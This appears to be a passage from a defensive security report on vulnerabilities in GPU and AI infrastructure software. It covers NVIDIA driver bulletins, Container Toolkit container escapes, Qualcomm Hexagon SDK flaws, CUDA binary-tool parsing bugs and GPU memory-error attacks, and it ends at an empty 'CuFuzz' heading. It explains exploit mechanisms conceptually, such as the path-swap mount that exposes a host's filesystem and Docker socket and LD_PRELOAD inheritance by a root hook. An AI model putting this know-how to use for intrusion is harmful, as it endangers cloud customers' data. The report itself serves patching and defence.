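Customers can do little to protect themselves from an attacker who controls the hypervisor. The hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, however carefully a customer has set up passwords and updates inside one. NHN Cloud asked customers to search their network records since 29 November for traffic to two addresses the attacker used. KBY Technologies warns that a match wouldn't prove theft, and that finding no match wouldn't rule it out, because the attacker may have used other addresses. Records from a separate firewall are more trustworthy than those inside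 a virtual machine, which the attacker could have altered.

### The September bulletin

NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September 2026 listed 98 flaws in its display driver, which is also the package that runs AI programs, and 16 in its virtual-GPU software. Reports on the NHN Cloud breach mention five of the flaws, all rated high severity, in the Linux and Windows drivers. Most of the five let an attacker run code or gain privileges. ThreatRoundup and Antipov both say there is no known link between these flaws and the breach.

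Earlier bulletins seem to have been much shorter. Underhill's article on the January 2026 bulletin describes one flaw in the Linux driver, two in the Windows driver and one in the Virtual GPU Manager. News articles often leave out less serious flaws, so the bulletin may have listed more than these four, but 114 is still a large increase.

According to GCVE, NVIDIA assigned 326 CVE numbers in 180 days, or almost two a day. The count is undated and covers all of NVIDIA's products, so it doesn't show whether driver flaws are becoming more common.

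The reason for the increase is unclear. Automated bug-finding is a plausible explanation, since a tool that reads source code or sends a driver altered inputs can find many similar mistakes at once. Anyone can run such a tool on NVIDIA's open Linux driver, and NVIDIA can also run it on the closed code. But a large manual review inside NVIDIA could have the same result. NVIDIA may also have changed how it counts, for instance by giving separate numbers to mistakes it used to group together or fix without a bulletin entry.

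A longer list of repaired flaws doesn't mean the driver has become less safe, since the flaws may be old and the update removes them. Servers that haven't been updated are at greater risk, because attackers can look for the repaired flaws by comparing the old and new drivers, as LevelBlue did.

The time operators spend on patching depends on the number of driver updates they have to install each year, more than on the number of flaws listed. One update repairs all the flaws for its version, so fixing 98 takes about as much work as fixing four. Operators save little by studying each flaw to decide which ones matter, and severity scores can be misleading, as with Quarkslab's null-pointer bug.

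### Why GPU servers are slow to patch

Linux can't unload a driver while a program is using it. Linux distributors offer "live patches" that repair parts of the kernel without a restart, but these don't normally cover NVIDIA's driver. An operator therefore has to empty the server first, which usually goes like this:

1. The operator tells the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, to stop sending new work to the server.
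2. Running jobs finish, move elsewhere or save their progress and stop.
3. The operator stops everything else that has the driver open, including monitoring agents.
4. The operator installs the new driver and its matching libraries, then reloads the driver or restarts the whole server.
5. A short test job checks that the GPUs and the connections between them work, and the scheduler starts using the server again.

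None of this is difficult on one machine, and it may take less than an hour once the server is empty, but emptying the server takes longer. A large training job spreads one model over many servers, and the GPUs exchange results after every step. If one server leaves, the others have to wait unless the operator has a spare to replace it. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, copies of the model from which they can restart, so an interruption loses only the work since the last checkpoint. Still, thousands of GPUs may sit idle during the restart. Operators may therefore be tempted to put off the update until the job ends, which could be weeks away.

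Servers that answer users' requests are easier to update. Several usually run copies of the same model, so an operator can take a few out of service at a time while the rest handle the requests. This works only if the rest have spare capacity, and spare GPUs are expensive.

A cloud provider can often move a running virtual machine to another host before maintenance without the customer noticing. This is much harder when the virtual machine directly controls a GPU, because part of the program's state is on the chip. The provider usually has to shut the virtual machine down, so it must agree on a time with the customer or impose one.

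Security updates cause fewer compatibility problems than operators sometimes fear, because a newer NVIDIA driver can normally run programs built for an older version of CUDA. Problems are more likely when someone installs a new version of PyTorch built for a CUDA release that the old driver doesn't support. A new driver can still change performance or introduce bugs, so a company that has spent months getting a training system to run reliably has good reason to test the driver first.

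NVIDIA reduces this risk by repairing several branches of the driver at the same time. An operator can stay on an older branch and receive the security fixes without most of the other changes. For an earlier bulletin, Abinaya, an editor at the website Cyber Security News, lists these fixed versions:

| Branch | Fixed Linux version | Fixed Windows version |
|---|---|---|
| R590 | 590.48.01 | 591.59 |
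| R580 | 580.126.09 | 582.16 |
| R570 | 570.211.01 | 573.96 |
| R535 | 535.288.01 | 539.64 |

A driver can still be vulnerable even if its version number is higher than that of a fixed driver from another branch. Version 570.211.01 contains the fix, for example, but early R580 drivers do not. An inventory tool therefore has to compare each driver with the fixed version for its own branch. Operators of virtual GPUs also have to get their update from a separate NVIDIA licensing portal and keep the host software compatible with the drivers inside the virtual machines.

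Who updates the driver depends on how the customer rents the GPU. A container uses the host's kernel driver, which only the provider can update. In a virtual machine with a whole GPU, the kernel driver runs inside the virtual machine, and updating it is often the customer's job. ThreatRoundup suggests asking the provider which driver version its shared machines run. KBY Technologies also suggests asking how quickly the provider installs fixes and how it keeps customers' access to the driver separate.

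Operators can limit the damage from an attack before they install an update. KBY Technologies recommends listing every GPU host with its driver version and the people who can start containers on it, then updating shared hosts first. It also recommends blocking outgoing connections that a server doesn't need. That might have made it harder for the attacker at NHN Cloud to communicate with the compromised machines, if equipment outside the hypervisor enforced the block. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can probably switch off any rules that the hypervisor enforces.

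Ordinary servers also usually need a restart to run a new Linux kernel, but restarting them is less disruptive. A company with a hundred interchangeable web servers can restart them one by one during the day, because each request lasts a fraction of a second. A training job can last for weeks and depend on every machine it uses. GPU operators can still patch quickly if they keep spare machines and save checkpoints often, so slow patching is partly a choice about cost.

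### GreenSection

Patching quickly helps only if a patch exists. In September 2026, GreenSection, a flaw in NVIDIA's Windows driver, became public along with a working exploit that anyone could use. Administrators had no update to install because NVIDIA did not yet have a fix.

Quarkslab, by contrast, waited for NVIDIA's fixes before it published its exploit. But a deadline like Quarkslab's puts pressure on a vendor only if the researcher is willing to publish when it passes, which will sometimes mean publishing without a fix. Publication also warns operators about a flaw that attackers may already have found. The argument for releasing a working exploit before there is a fix is weaker, because a description of the flaw and of who is at risk gives operators most of the warning and leaves attackers with more work to do.

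Operators have few good options in this situation. They can often switch off a faulty feature on a web server, but a GPU is useless without its driver. They can stop untrusted users from running programs on the machine, which is reasonable for an office computer but close to impossible for a cloud company, because its customers pay to run their own programs. If they have enough hardware, they can also give each customer separate machines until a fix arrives.

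GreenSection has limited relevance to AI data centres, because most of their servers run Linux. NVIDIA builds its Windows and Linux drivers partly from the same code, so a flaw in one can also exist in the other, but it is unclear whether the GreenSection flaw does. Linux operators who hear about a Windows exploit could search NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver for the same mistake, but few have the staff to do so in the days before attackers do the same.

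## Container escapes through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

An attacker may still be able to escape from a GPU container to its host when the driver is up to date. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the open-source software that gives containers access to a GPU, runs on the host as root (the Linux administrator account) and takes some of its input from the container. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, found two flaws in the toolkit that each let a container take over its host. Neither attack depended on memory corruption or lucky timing, the two things that made Quarkslab's driver exploit fragile.

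Wiz had been investigating AI services such as Hugging Face and Replicate, where containers from different customers often share a GPU. It wanted to know whether the shared chip could expose one customer's models or prompts to another. Its researchers began with NVIDIA's kernel modules, SDK and runtime tools, but put the GPU research aside when they saw how many ways there might be to escape a container through the toolkit.

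### How a container gets a GPU

A container starts from an image, a package of files and settings chosen by whoever builds it. An AI service that accepts customers' images may be accepting them from strangers.

Most container images include all the libraries their programs need. They depend on the host only for the Linux kernel, whose developers try hard to keep system calls working across versions. GPU programs are harder to package, because NVIDIA's user-mode driver normally has to match the host's kernel driver exactly, and someone building an image can't know which version each host will have. The toolkit solves this by adding the host's driver libraries to the container as it starts.

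Wiz describes how this works with Docker, a popular tool for running containers:

1. Docker writes a description of the container and passes it to NVIDIA's runtime.
2. NVIDIA's runtime adds a hook, a program that runs automatically at a set point in the container's life, and passes the description to runc, the tool that creates the container.
3. runc sets up the container's separate view of files and processes, then runs the hook on the host.
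4. The hook mounts the GPU's device files and driver libraries in the container, which makes them appear there without copying them.
5. runc applies the remaining restrictions and starts the container's main program.

The hook runs as root on the host and works inside directories that an attacker may have designed, before all of the container's restrictions are in place. The attacker's programs haven't started at that point, but the files and settings in an image can be enough to exploit the hook.

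The toolkit is also easy to overlook. It comes preinstalled in many AI platforms and virtual machine images. On Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs it automatically. Since September 2024, NVIDIA has acknowledged at least five flaws in the toolkit with scores above 8:

| CVE | Made public | Type of mistake | CVSS | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
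| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Path changes after the check | 9.0 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Path changes after the check | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Hook inherits the image's settings | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | July 2025 | Hook follows links from the image | 8.5 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Something changes after the check | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

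### Newer libraries on an older driver

Some images include their own driver libraries. A company may want to use a new version of CUDA on servers with an older driver, because updating the driver means first moving workloads off each server. NVIDIA supports this through a feature called forward compatibility. It provides compatibility libraries, which are newer user-mode driver files that can work with an older kernel driver, even though the two versions must normally match. For example, the compatibility package for CUDA 12.8 contains libraries from the 570 driver series, according to the security blogger kidbomb in *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*.

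CUDA forward compatibility works only if programs in the container find the newer libraries instead of the host's. The toolkit therefore looked for compatibility libraries in the image and mounted them in the container's standard library directory. As a result, a root process on the host handled files chosen by the image's author. CVE-2024-0132 was a mistake in the code that handled them.

The toolkit first searched the image for files with suitable names and followed any symbolic links (files that point to another location) to find where each path led. This kept every path inside the container. It later mounted the files one at a time using the saved paths, without checking again where they led, which is known as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

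An attacker usually has to change a file at exactly the right moment to exploit such a flaw. Wiz didn't need to, because the toolkit itself changed the container's filesystem as it mounted each file. Wiz arranged the files in an image so that one mount redirected a later path outside the container, and the toolkit then mounted the host's entire filesystem inside the container.

The mount was read-only, but it still exposed passwords, keys and other customers' data on the host. It also exposed Docker's socket, a special file through which Docker receives commands. Linux lets a program send messages through a socket even on a read-only mount. Wiz used the socket to make Docker start a new container with full privileges, which gave Wiz control of the host.

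According to NVIDIA's description, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), the flaw affected the toolkit's default configuration, so even someone who had never heard of forward compatibility could be vulnerable. An attacker could rent a container from an AI service, or publish a tempting image and wait for someone to run it. Wiz points out that the host doesn't have to be reachable from the internet, so a firewall wouldn't necessarily help.

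Wiz found that the exploit worked at several cloud providers, which its technical article doesn't name. In some cases, the flaw let an attacker take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. Wiz's later article *NVIDIAScape* says "similar container escape flaws" gave its researchers access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, though it isn't certain that they used this exact flaw. These were researchers' tests on commercial services, which are stronger evidence than a demonstration on a laptop. The flaw also affected containers inside gVisor's sandbox, but Wiz's method of taking over the host needed changes to work there.

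### The first patch

NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September 2024, 25 days after Wiz reported the flaw. That was much faster than its response to Quarkslab, but the fix was incomplete. A malicious image could still get the host's filesystem mounted, and NVIDIA gave the remaining flaw a separate identifier, CVE-2025-23359.

The sources disagree a little about who noticed the flaw. Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team, but Trend Micro, another security company, says it found the flaw while reviewing the patch. According to the Zero Day Initiative's advisory on the flaw (2025), Trend Micro's Dre Cura reported it on 11 February 2025, and publication followed on 19 February. Eight days is very little time to produce a fix, so NVIDIA was probably already working on one when Cura reported the flaw.

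Almost five months passed between the September update and the public advisory, and operators who had installed the update had good reason to think they were safe. Wiz kept the technical details secret during this time, which made an attack less likely. But secrecy offers limited protection for open-source software, because anyone could study the patch, as Trend Micro did.

The second, more drastic fix came in version 1.17.4, which stopped mounting compatibility libraries from the image by default, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. This is safer than adding another check, because the code can't mount the wrong path if it doesn't run. Operators who need the old behaviour can restore it with a setting, but Trend Micro warns that doing so makes version 1.17.4 vulnerable again.

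### NVIDIAScape

Some customers still needed to run new CUDA libraries on old drivers. NVIDIA restored the feature as a separate hook in the next release, 1.17.5. Wiz then found that a hostile image could run its own code through this hook, and named the flaw NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266).

A Linux program receives environment variables, which are named settings such as the user's language, from the program that starts it. An image can define these variables for the programs in its container. The new hook was a type that inherits the container's variables unless its definition supplies others, and NVIDIA's definition supplied none. The hook therefore ran as root on the host with settings chosen by whoever built the image.

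The environment variable LD_PRELOAD, which developers use for debugging, makes Linux load an extra library into a program as it starts. Linux ignores the variable when an ordinary user starts a program that gains extra privileges, because otherwise anyone could use it to run code as root. That protection didn't apply here because the hook was already running as root. The image could supply both the variable and the library, and the hook would run the library's code with full control of the host.

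A second post, kidbomb's *CVE 2025-23266*, traces the inheritance to runc. In a comment in runc's source code, the developers describe it as a historical behaviour that isn't part of the container standard and that they are afraid to change. The comment is about a different type of hook, so it doesn't fully explain the NVIDIA case. But if kidbomb is right, the flaw arose because runc kept an old behaviour for compatibility and NVIDIA didn't allow for it.

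NVIDIA fixed the flaw by giving each hook a variable of its own, which stops the hook from inheriting the image's variables. A future hook could have the same flaw if its author forgot to include a variable. The release notes for version 1.17.8 mention only a new debugging variable, in a list of minor bug fixes. NVIDIA announced the flaw in a separate security bulletin, so an operator who read only the release notes could easily have missed the reason to update.

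Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz demonstrated the attack on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for new exploits and passes the details to the software's makers. They won $30,000 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz released a complete exploit two days later.

Two days is little time to update a large fleet, and Wiz had waited months with the earlier flaw. Waiting might have helped less in this case, because the exploit is only a few lines long and a skilled attacker could probably have worked it out from the bulletin and the published fix.

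NVIDIA scored the flaw at 9.0, compared with 7.0 for the driver flaw that IBM's researchers most likely used to escape a container in Azure. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) explains some of the difference. It rates the attack as easy and the flaw as reaching beyond the faulty component, for which CVSS adds points. CISA's assessment in the same record lists no known exploitation, but this is not very reassuring because CISA made the assessment the day after Wiz published.

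### Versions and the 37% estimate

NVIDIAScape affected the toolkit up to version 1.17.7 and the GPU Operator up to 25.3.0. The Hacker News gives the fixed versions as 1.17.8 and 25.3.1. Wiz's article also lists 25.3.1 as affected, but this looks like a mistake, because its instructions call for a separate fix only in earlier versions. The same toolkit update fixed a flaw in another hook, which refreshes the container's list of libraries. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23267* says that a malicious image could exploit the way this hook followed links.

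Administrators who couldn't update immediately could disable the compatibility hook in the toolkit's configuration or through the GPU Operator. Doing so might stop images that rely on newer CUDA libraries from working on older drivers. GPU Operator users could also install the fixed toolkit without updating the GPU Operator itself.

Some operators may have missed the fix because of an unrelated bug. Version 1.17.7 caused containers to fail in certain setups, so NVIDIA advised affected users to "pin" version 1.17.6, which stops the system from installing newer versions. That was reasonable advice at the time, but anyone who forgot to remove the pin would have kept a version vulnerable to NVIDIAScape.

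Wiz estimated that NVIDIAScape affected 37% of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News. Wiz's estimate for the 2024 flaw was over 35%. Wiz sells cloud security, including a tool that searches for these flaws, so it benefits when a problem looks widespread. It doesn't explain in its articles on the two flaws how it reached these figures. They may come from its own customers, who aren't necessarily typical.

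Even if 37% is accurate, fewer environments were in serious danger. A company may have had the faulty version on one server that ran only its own images. Some installations of affected versions were also probably not exploitable as configured. To reproduce the attack on version 1.17.7, kidbomb set the toolkit to use the compatibility hook, but NVIDIA's notes give a different default for that version. The greatest danger was at AI services that run customers' images on shared hosts. These services may be a small share of cloud environments, but they hold many companies' data.

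### Ordinary mistakes in an unusual job

Neither attack depends on anything unusual about a GPU. Checking a path too early and passing untrusted settings to a privileged program are old errors that occur in many kinds of software. In *gpu-sentinel*, lucavauda reproduced the NVIDIAScape type of escape on a laptop without using a GPU, with a deliberately faulty hook in place of NVIDIA's. This shows that the mechanism is general, but not that other companies' hooks contain the same mistake.

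The need for this code is more specific to accelerators. A web server's container can use the host's kernel without help, but a GPU container needs privileged software to assemble the right driver libraries each time it starts. Forward compatibility makes this harder because some of those libraries come from an untrusted image.

Compatibility libraries also let operators run new software while postponing driver updates. As operators postpone more updates, the feature becomes more useful to them, which makes it harder for NVIDIA to remove.

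Forward compatibility doesn't explain every toolkit flaw. NVIDIA's record lists some versions older than 1.17.5, which predate the compatibility hook, as vulnerable to NVIDIAScape in one mode, so other hooks must have inherited variables in the same way. NVIDIA's notes also don't connect compatibility libraries with CVE-2024-0134, a flaw fixed in version 1.17.0 that let links created during start-up lead outside the container.

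The fix is an ordinary software update. The toolkit does its work when a container starts, so an operator can usually update it without unloading the driver or interrupting running jobs. This makes a delay in patching the toolkit harder to justify than a delay in patching the driver.

AMD's containers generally need less from the host. AMD's kernel driver is part of Linux, and its images normally carry their own user-mode libraries, so the host mostly has to provide device files. AMD also offers a container toolkit, but none of the research described here tested it or the equivalent tools for Intel's chips.

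### The Container Device Interface

NVIDIA has since moved most users to adding GPUs through the Container Device Interface (CDI), an open specification that lets container software support devices from any maker. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) explains that each device has a name made up of its vendor, its class and a unique label. NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface* says the toolkit has been able to generate CDI descriptions for its GPUs since version 1.12.0. Each description lists what a container needs to use the device, including device files, host libraries and any hooks.

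With CDI, the container software reads this list and does the mounting itself. The toolkit doesn't run the older code that searched an image for libraries and mounted what it found, so CVE-2024-0132 had no effect. This is why Podman, an alternative to Docker that supports CDI directly, was safe. An administrator can also inspect a fixed list more easily than the behavior of a program that runs as each container starts.

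CDI still uses hooks, however, and did not protect against NVIDIAScape. In versions before 1.17.5, CDI was the only mode with that flaw. Operators who had switched to CDI to avoid the first flaw were therefore exposed to the second earlier than those who had kept the older mode. Wiz's instructions for disabling the compatibility hook use the older mode's configuration file, and CDI was vulnerable before that hook existed, so updating was the safer choice for CDI users.

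In version 1.18.0, NVIDIA made CDI the default and deprecated the older mode, which remains available. This change is probably good for security, since the default no longer depends on the code behind the first flaw. NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support* also recommends CDI for the GPU Operator but explains how to return to the older software.

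Newer versions have also had problems. Version 1.18.2 fixed a bug that gave a container access to every GPU on the machine when it was configured to have none. NVIDIA lists this as an ordinary bug, but it could matter for security because a container that should have had no access to the GPU driver may have been able to send it ioctls.

### Flaws found in 2026

Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that a member of IBM's X-Force team who uses the name chompie broke out of a container through the toolkit on 14 May 2026, a year after Wiz's demonstration. The exploit used a single bug and won $50,000. Interrupt Labs also tried to exploit the toolkit that day but couldn't get its attack working in the time allowed. The contest's results don't describe chompie's bug.

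NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260 on 1 July 2026, about seven weeks later. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists it as another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, affecting the toolkit up to version 1.19.0 and the GPU Operator up to 26.3.1. It may be the bug from the contest, but no source confirms this. Its score of 8.5 is lower than the 2024 flaw's, partly because NVIDIA considers the newer flaw difficult to exploit.

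The public records also don't show whether the flaw is in CDI, the older mode or both. If it is only in the older mode, NVIDIA's change of default to CDI has already protected most new installations. A flaw in CDI would mean that NVIDIA has repeated the type of mistake that didn't affect CDI in 2024.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version 1.19.1 as the fix and offers no practical workaround for people who can't install it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260*, a listing that draws on public databases, showed no sign of an attack or a published exploit as of 13 November 2026. But it gives no fixed version and includes AI-generated advice to monitor NVIDIA's announcements until an official fix appears. An operator who followed that advice could leave a server vulnerable even though the update is already available.

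More flaws may follow. huntr, a site that handles bug reports for AI software, lists several claimed container escapes from March and May 2026 on its page *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit*. Two concern CDI hooks. One describes a race over symbolic links and is labelled "duplicate", which suggests that someone had already reported the problem. The other concerns a hook that changes file permissions, which NVIDIA turned off by default in version 1.18.0, and huntr still lists that report as pending. Neither entry shows that NVIDIA has accepted the claim, but both suggest that people looking for escapes have started to examine CDI.

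## Flaws in development kits and in the code they produce

Operators can fix flaws in NVIDIA's driver or its Container Toolkit by installing a new version. A flaw in an SDK can be harder to remove, because parts of the kit end up inside the programs developers build with it. The clearest example is Qualcomm's Hexagon SDK, which developers use to program the signal processors in Qualcomm's phone chips.

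### Qualcomm's Hexagon SDK

Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips contain a CPU, a GPU and up to four Hexagon digital signal processors (DSPs). One DSP handles camera images and neural networks, and another handles sound. In *Over 400 vulnerabilities on Qualcomm’s Snapdragon chip threaten mobile phones’ usability worldwide* (2020), the security company Check Point announced that it had found more than 400 vulnerable pieces of code on one of these DSPs. It named the research Achilles and withheld the technical details until phone makers had fixes. Nine months later, Makkaveev's *Pwn2Own Qualcomm DSP* (2021) supplied many of those details.

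A phone app can't directly call a function that runs on the DSP. It calls a "stub" on the CPU, which packs the function's arguments into a message. The kernel driver passes the message to the DSP, where a "skeleton" library unpacks it and calls the real function. Because this code is tedious to write, the Hexagon SDK generates the stub and the skeleton from the developer's list of functions and their arguments.

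The skeletons that the development kit generated checked lengths incorrectly. When an app sends a piece of text, the message gives its length twice, and the skeleton compares the two. The skeleton treated them as signed numbers, which can be negative, so an attacker could send a false length that counted as negative and passed as small enough. The skeleton then used the false length to calculate a memory address and read outside the area it was supposed to use. A similar mistake in the code for copying buffers let an attacker write past the end of a buffer.

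Qualcomm's stub fills in the lengths correctly, so normal use would never reveal the problem. But an app can skip the stub and send its own messages, just as a program can send ioctls to NVIDIA's driver without going through CUDA.

Makkaveev found the flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and recording the crashes. The libraries run only on Hexagon processors, so Check Point used an emulator that imitates one on a PC, after fixing many bugs in the emulator. Every library Check Point tested crashed. Most of the crashes were in the skeletons rather than in the functions behind them, which suggested that the flaws came from the SDK. Makkaveev then found the faulty checks in the code that the SDK generates for hexagon_nn, a neural-network library included in the kit.

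The figure of 400 vulnerabilities is a bit misleading, because the 2021 article describes about 400 unique crashes in dozens of libraries. Some crashes may not be exploitable, and many probably come from the same few lines of generated code. Qualcomm assigned six CVE numbers to the flaws in the libraries. Even so, copying a single mistake into dozens of libraries gives an attacker many places to exploit it.

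Check Point also warned in 2020 of worse consequences than its later evidence showed, saying attackers could turn a phone into a "perfect spying tool" and take photos, call recordings and location data without any action by the user. Makkaveev later showed that a malicious app could run its own code on the DSPs of phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Sony and other makers, then gain higher privileges there through flaws in the DSP's drivers. The app could then control the camera's video stream and hide from antivirus software, which doesn't scan Hexagon code.

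This is serious, but it doesn't give an attacker control of the whole phone. The Android services that open files for the DSP can reach only DSP-related files, and Google's Pixel phones block ordinary apps from the DSP's driver. Qualcomm told SiliconANGLE (2020) that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaws.

### Why repairing the kit isn't enough

SecurityWeek reported that flaws in the Hexagon SDK had put hundreds of vulnerabilities into code from Qualcomm and other companies. Once Qualcomm corrects the SDK's code generator, new libraries won't have these flaws, but existing libraries will, because the old code is compiled into them. To fix a library, the company that makes it has to regenerate the skeleton code, rebuild and test the library, and get it signed. The phone maker then has to deliver it to users. A company that no longer maintains a library may never fix it.

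At first, even replacing the library on a phone didn't remove the risk. The DSP checked that a library had a valid signature from Qualcomm but didn't check its version. A malicious app could therefore include an old, vulnerable library, whose signature was still valid, and make the DSP load it instead of the repaired copy.

The DSP also accepted libraries made for other phones. A flaw in a library that Sony used could therefore expose a Samsung phone that had never contained it. This is worse than ordinary code reuse, where a company can protect its customers by removing the faulty component from its products.

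To prevent this, the processor must refuse to load old versions, for example by checking a list of blocked libraries. Makkaveev writes that Qualcomm's November 2020 security patch fixed all the reported issues, but does not say how it dealt with the old libraries. The patch also had to reach the phones. NDTV reported that Yaniv Balmas, Check Point's head of cyber research, warned in August 2020 that Qualcomm's fix was "sadly not the end of the story".

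### Tools that read compiled GPU programs

NVIDIA's CUDA Toolkit, a separate product from the Container Toolkit, includes two tools for inspecting compiled GPU programs. cuobjdump lists the contents of a program file and can also find GPU code embedded in an ordinary executable. nvdisasm turns the GPU's machine instructions into readable text. Neither tool runs the program it examines, so using them to study a suspicious file can seem safe.

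Reading a compiled program can be dangerous because the file contains tables that give the size and position of its parts, and an attacker can fill them with false values. If the tool that reads the file uses these values without checking them, it may read or write in the wrong part of its own memory. Programs that open images, fonts and documents have had this problem for decades.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, fuzzed the two tools for a month and found nine integer overflows and out-of-bounds reads, six in cuobjdump and three in nvdisasm. NVIDIA fixed them in February 2025, about four months after the report. All nine have low severity scores, from 2.8 to 3.3, and most could only crash the tool or leak a little data. The description of one, CVE-2024-53873, also mentions code execution, which seems inconsistent with its score of 3.3.

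A more serious flaw followed in September 2025. *NVIDIA cuobjdump DWARF debug abbreviations parsing arbitrary code execution vulnerability* (2025), from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes how cuobjdump copied debugging information from a file into a fixed-size area of its stack without checking that it would fit. An attacker could use a malicious file to overwrite the return address, the saved location where a program continues after a function ends, and so control what the program did next. Talos scored the flaw at 7.8, and NVIDIA took more than six months to fix it.

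Flaws like this keep appearing. Launchpad's *CVE 2022-21821* describes an earlier integer overflow in cuobjdump that might also have let a file run code. Stack.watch's *NVIDIA Cuda Toolkit* lists further low-severity flaws in both tools from September 2025.

An attacker would usually need someone to download a malicious file and run one of the tools on it, and could send the file with a request for help with a bug. The attacker would gain only that person's rights, not control of the machine. Most CUDA users never inspect GPU programs, but those who do tend to be developers and security researchers, whose accounts may hold source code, cloud passwords or unreleased models.

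Automated systems are probably more exposed, because they may run the tools on every file they receive. *WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a defence that uses nvdisasm, and sometimes cuobjdump, to work out what each GPU program does. This is reasonable because WarpGuard is meant for programs that may have bugs but aren't malicious. But a cloud company that scanned its customers' programs this way could be attacked through the files it was checking. It would be safer to run the tools in a virtual machine with no passwords or network access, and to delete the machine afterwards.

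### The Video Codec SDK

A flaw in a kit matters more when the faulty code runs in a product and processes data from strangers. On 24 November 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-65135, a buffer overflow in the Linux version of its Video Codec SDK, which programs use to compress and decompress video on NVIDIA chips. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026), the flaw could let an attacker run code, steal or change data, or crash a system.

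NVIDIA's advisory covers ten flaws in Jetson devices (small computers for robots and cameras) and IGX Thor (a computer for industrial and medical equipment). Only CVE-2026-65135 is critical, with a score of 9.8. A score that high normally means an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without an account or anyone's help. None of the driver or container flaws described earlier scored above 9.0.

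A malicious video is the most obvious way to attack a video library, though CVE-2026-65135 may not work this way. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64832* (2026) describes a flaw of that kind from July 2026, with a severity score of 8.8. A crafted video could make FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program, free the same memory twice when it used NVIDIA's hardware decoder. The flaw was in FFmpeg's own code, so updating NVIDIA's software wouldn't have fixed it.

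AI systems often take in video automatically, without anyone having to open a suspicious file. A robot may analyse a stream from a networked camera, and an online service may process whatever its users upload.

NVIDIA's update fixes the Video Codec flaw for every program at once if the faulty code is in a library that belongs to the device's system software. If developers have built the code into their own applications, each of them has to release an update, as with the Hexagon libraries. Robots and medical devices may also wait longer for updates than servers, because their makers often have to test a change before customers can install it.

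### Memory errors on the GPU

Developers also introduce mistakes in the programs they write for the GPU. CUDA is based on C++, which doesn't stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer. This mistake is easy to make because of how GPU programs divide their work. A program that adds two lists may start thousands of threads and have each one handle the item that matches its number. Threads start in blocks of fixed size, so there are often more threads than items, and the program needs a check that keeps the extra ones from doing anything. If that check is missing or off by one, extra threads write past the end of the output list.

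The effect of an overflow depends on which memory the program overruns. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) distinguishes global memory, which all threads share, from local memory, which is private to each thread. Global memory holds most of a program's data, so an overflow there could change a model's weights or another request's results. Local memory can hold a function's return address, so an overflow there may let an attacker choose which instructions the thread runs.

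The GPU's page tables normally confine the damage from a bug in GPU code to one process, but AI services often handle many users' requests in the same process. *CuFuzz* considers attacks in which an ordinary user of a service sends input that triggers a bug in the service's GPU code.

CPUs have better defences against such bugs. A CPU usually stops a program at the exact instruction that touches forbidden memory, while a GPU may report the error late or not at all. Intel and Arm processors can also check return addresses in hardware, but Santos-Grueiro notes that these features don't cover code running on an NVIDIA GPU.

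To measure the difference, CuFuzz's developers wrote 100 small tests, each with a deliberate memory error, and compared several ways of detecting them:

| Method | Errors detected out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPU with no added protection | 8 |
| Compute Sanitizer, NVIDIA's debugging tool | 36 |
| CuFuzz with AddressSanitizer, a CPU debugging tool | 48 |
| cuCatch, an NVIDIA research tool | 64 (estimate) |

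The unprotected GPU detected only incorrect attempts to free memory and missed every read or write outside a buffer. The figure for cuCatch is an estimate based on its published description, because NVIDIA hasn't released the tool. The tests cover many types of error evenly, but some types are much more common than others in real programs, so the percentages don't show what share of real bugs each method would catch.

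### Attacks on GPU code

Researchers have shown that attackers can use GPU memory errors to control what a program does, as well as to corrupt its results. Santos-Grueiro summarises the main attacks. In 2024, Guo, Zhang and Yang used memory errors on modern NVIDIA GPUs to inject their own code and to redirect a program by overwriting its return address. In 2025, Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert showed that crafted input could make a GPU program run a chain of instructions taken from its own code. This technique, called return-oriented programming, lets an attacker make a program do new things without adding code.

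These attacks require a program with a suitable bug, and such bugs may be rare. To hijack a return on a GPU, an attacker needs a program that saves the return address in memory, a bug that can reach that location, and a later instruction that loads and uses the altered address. Many GPU programs never save a return address in memory, because the compiler often copies a function's code into the place that calls it, so there is no return, or keeps the address in a register, where an overflow can't reach it.

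Santos-Grueiro searched existing third-party programs for vulnerable returns and found some candidates, but could not show that an attacker could reach and exploit any of them. In a separate check of 125 compiled files, 86 had no returns to attack and no indirect jumps, which take their destination from a stored value that can change. This suggests that hijacking GPU code is harder than the laboratory attacks might imply, though a single search can't rule it out in other programs.

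An attacker can also do harm without hijacking a function's return. Several public CUDA programs keep tables of function addresses in GPU memory, and an attacker who can change an entry may be able to make the program call the wrong function. An attacker might also alter a model's answers by changing the model's numbers, without redirecting the program.

### CuFuzz

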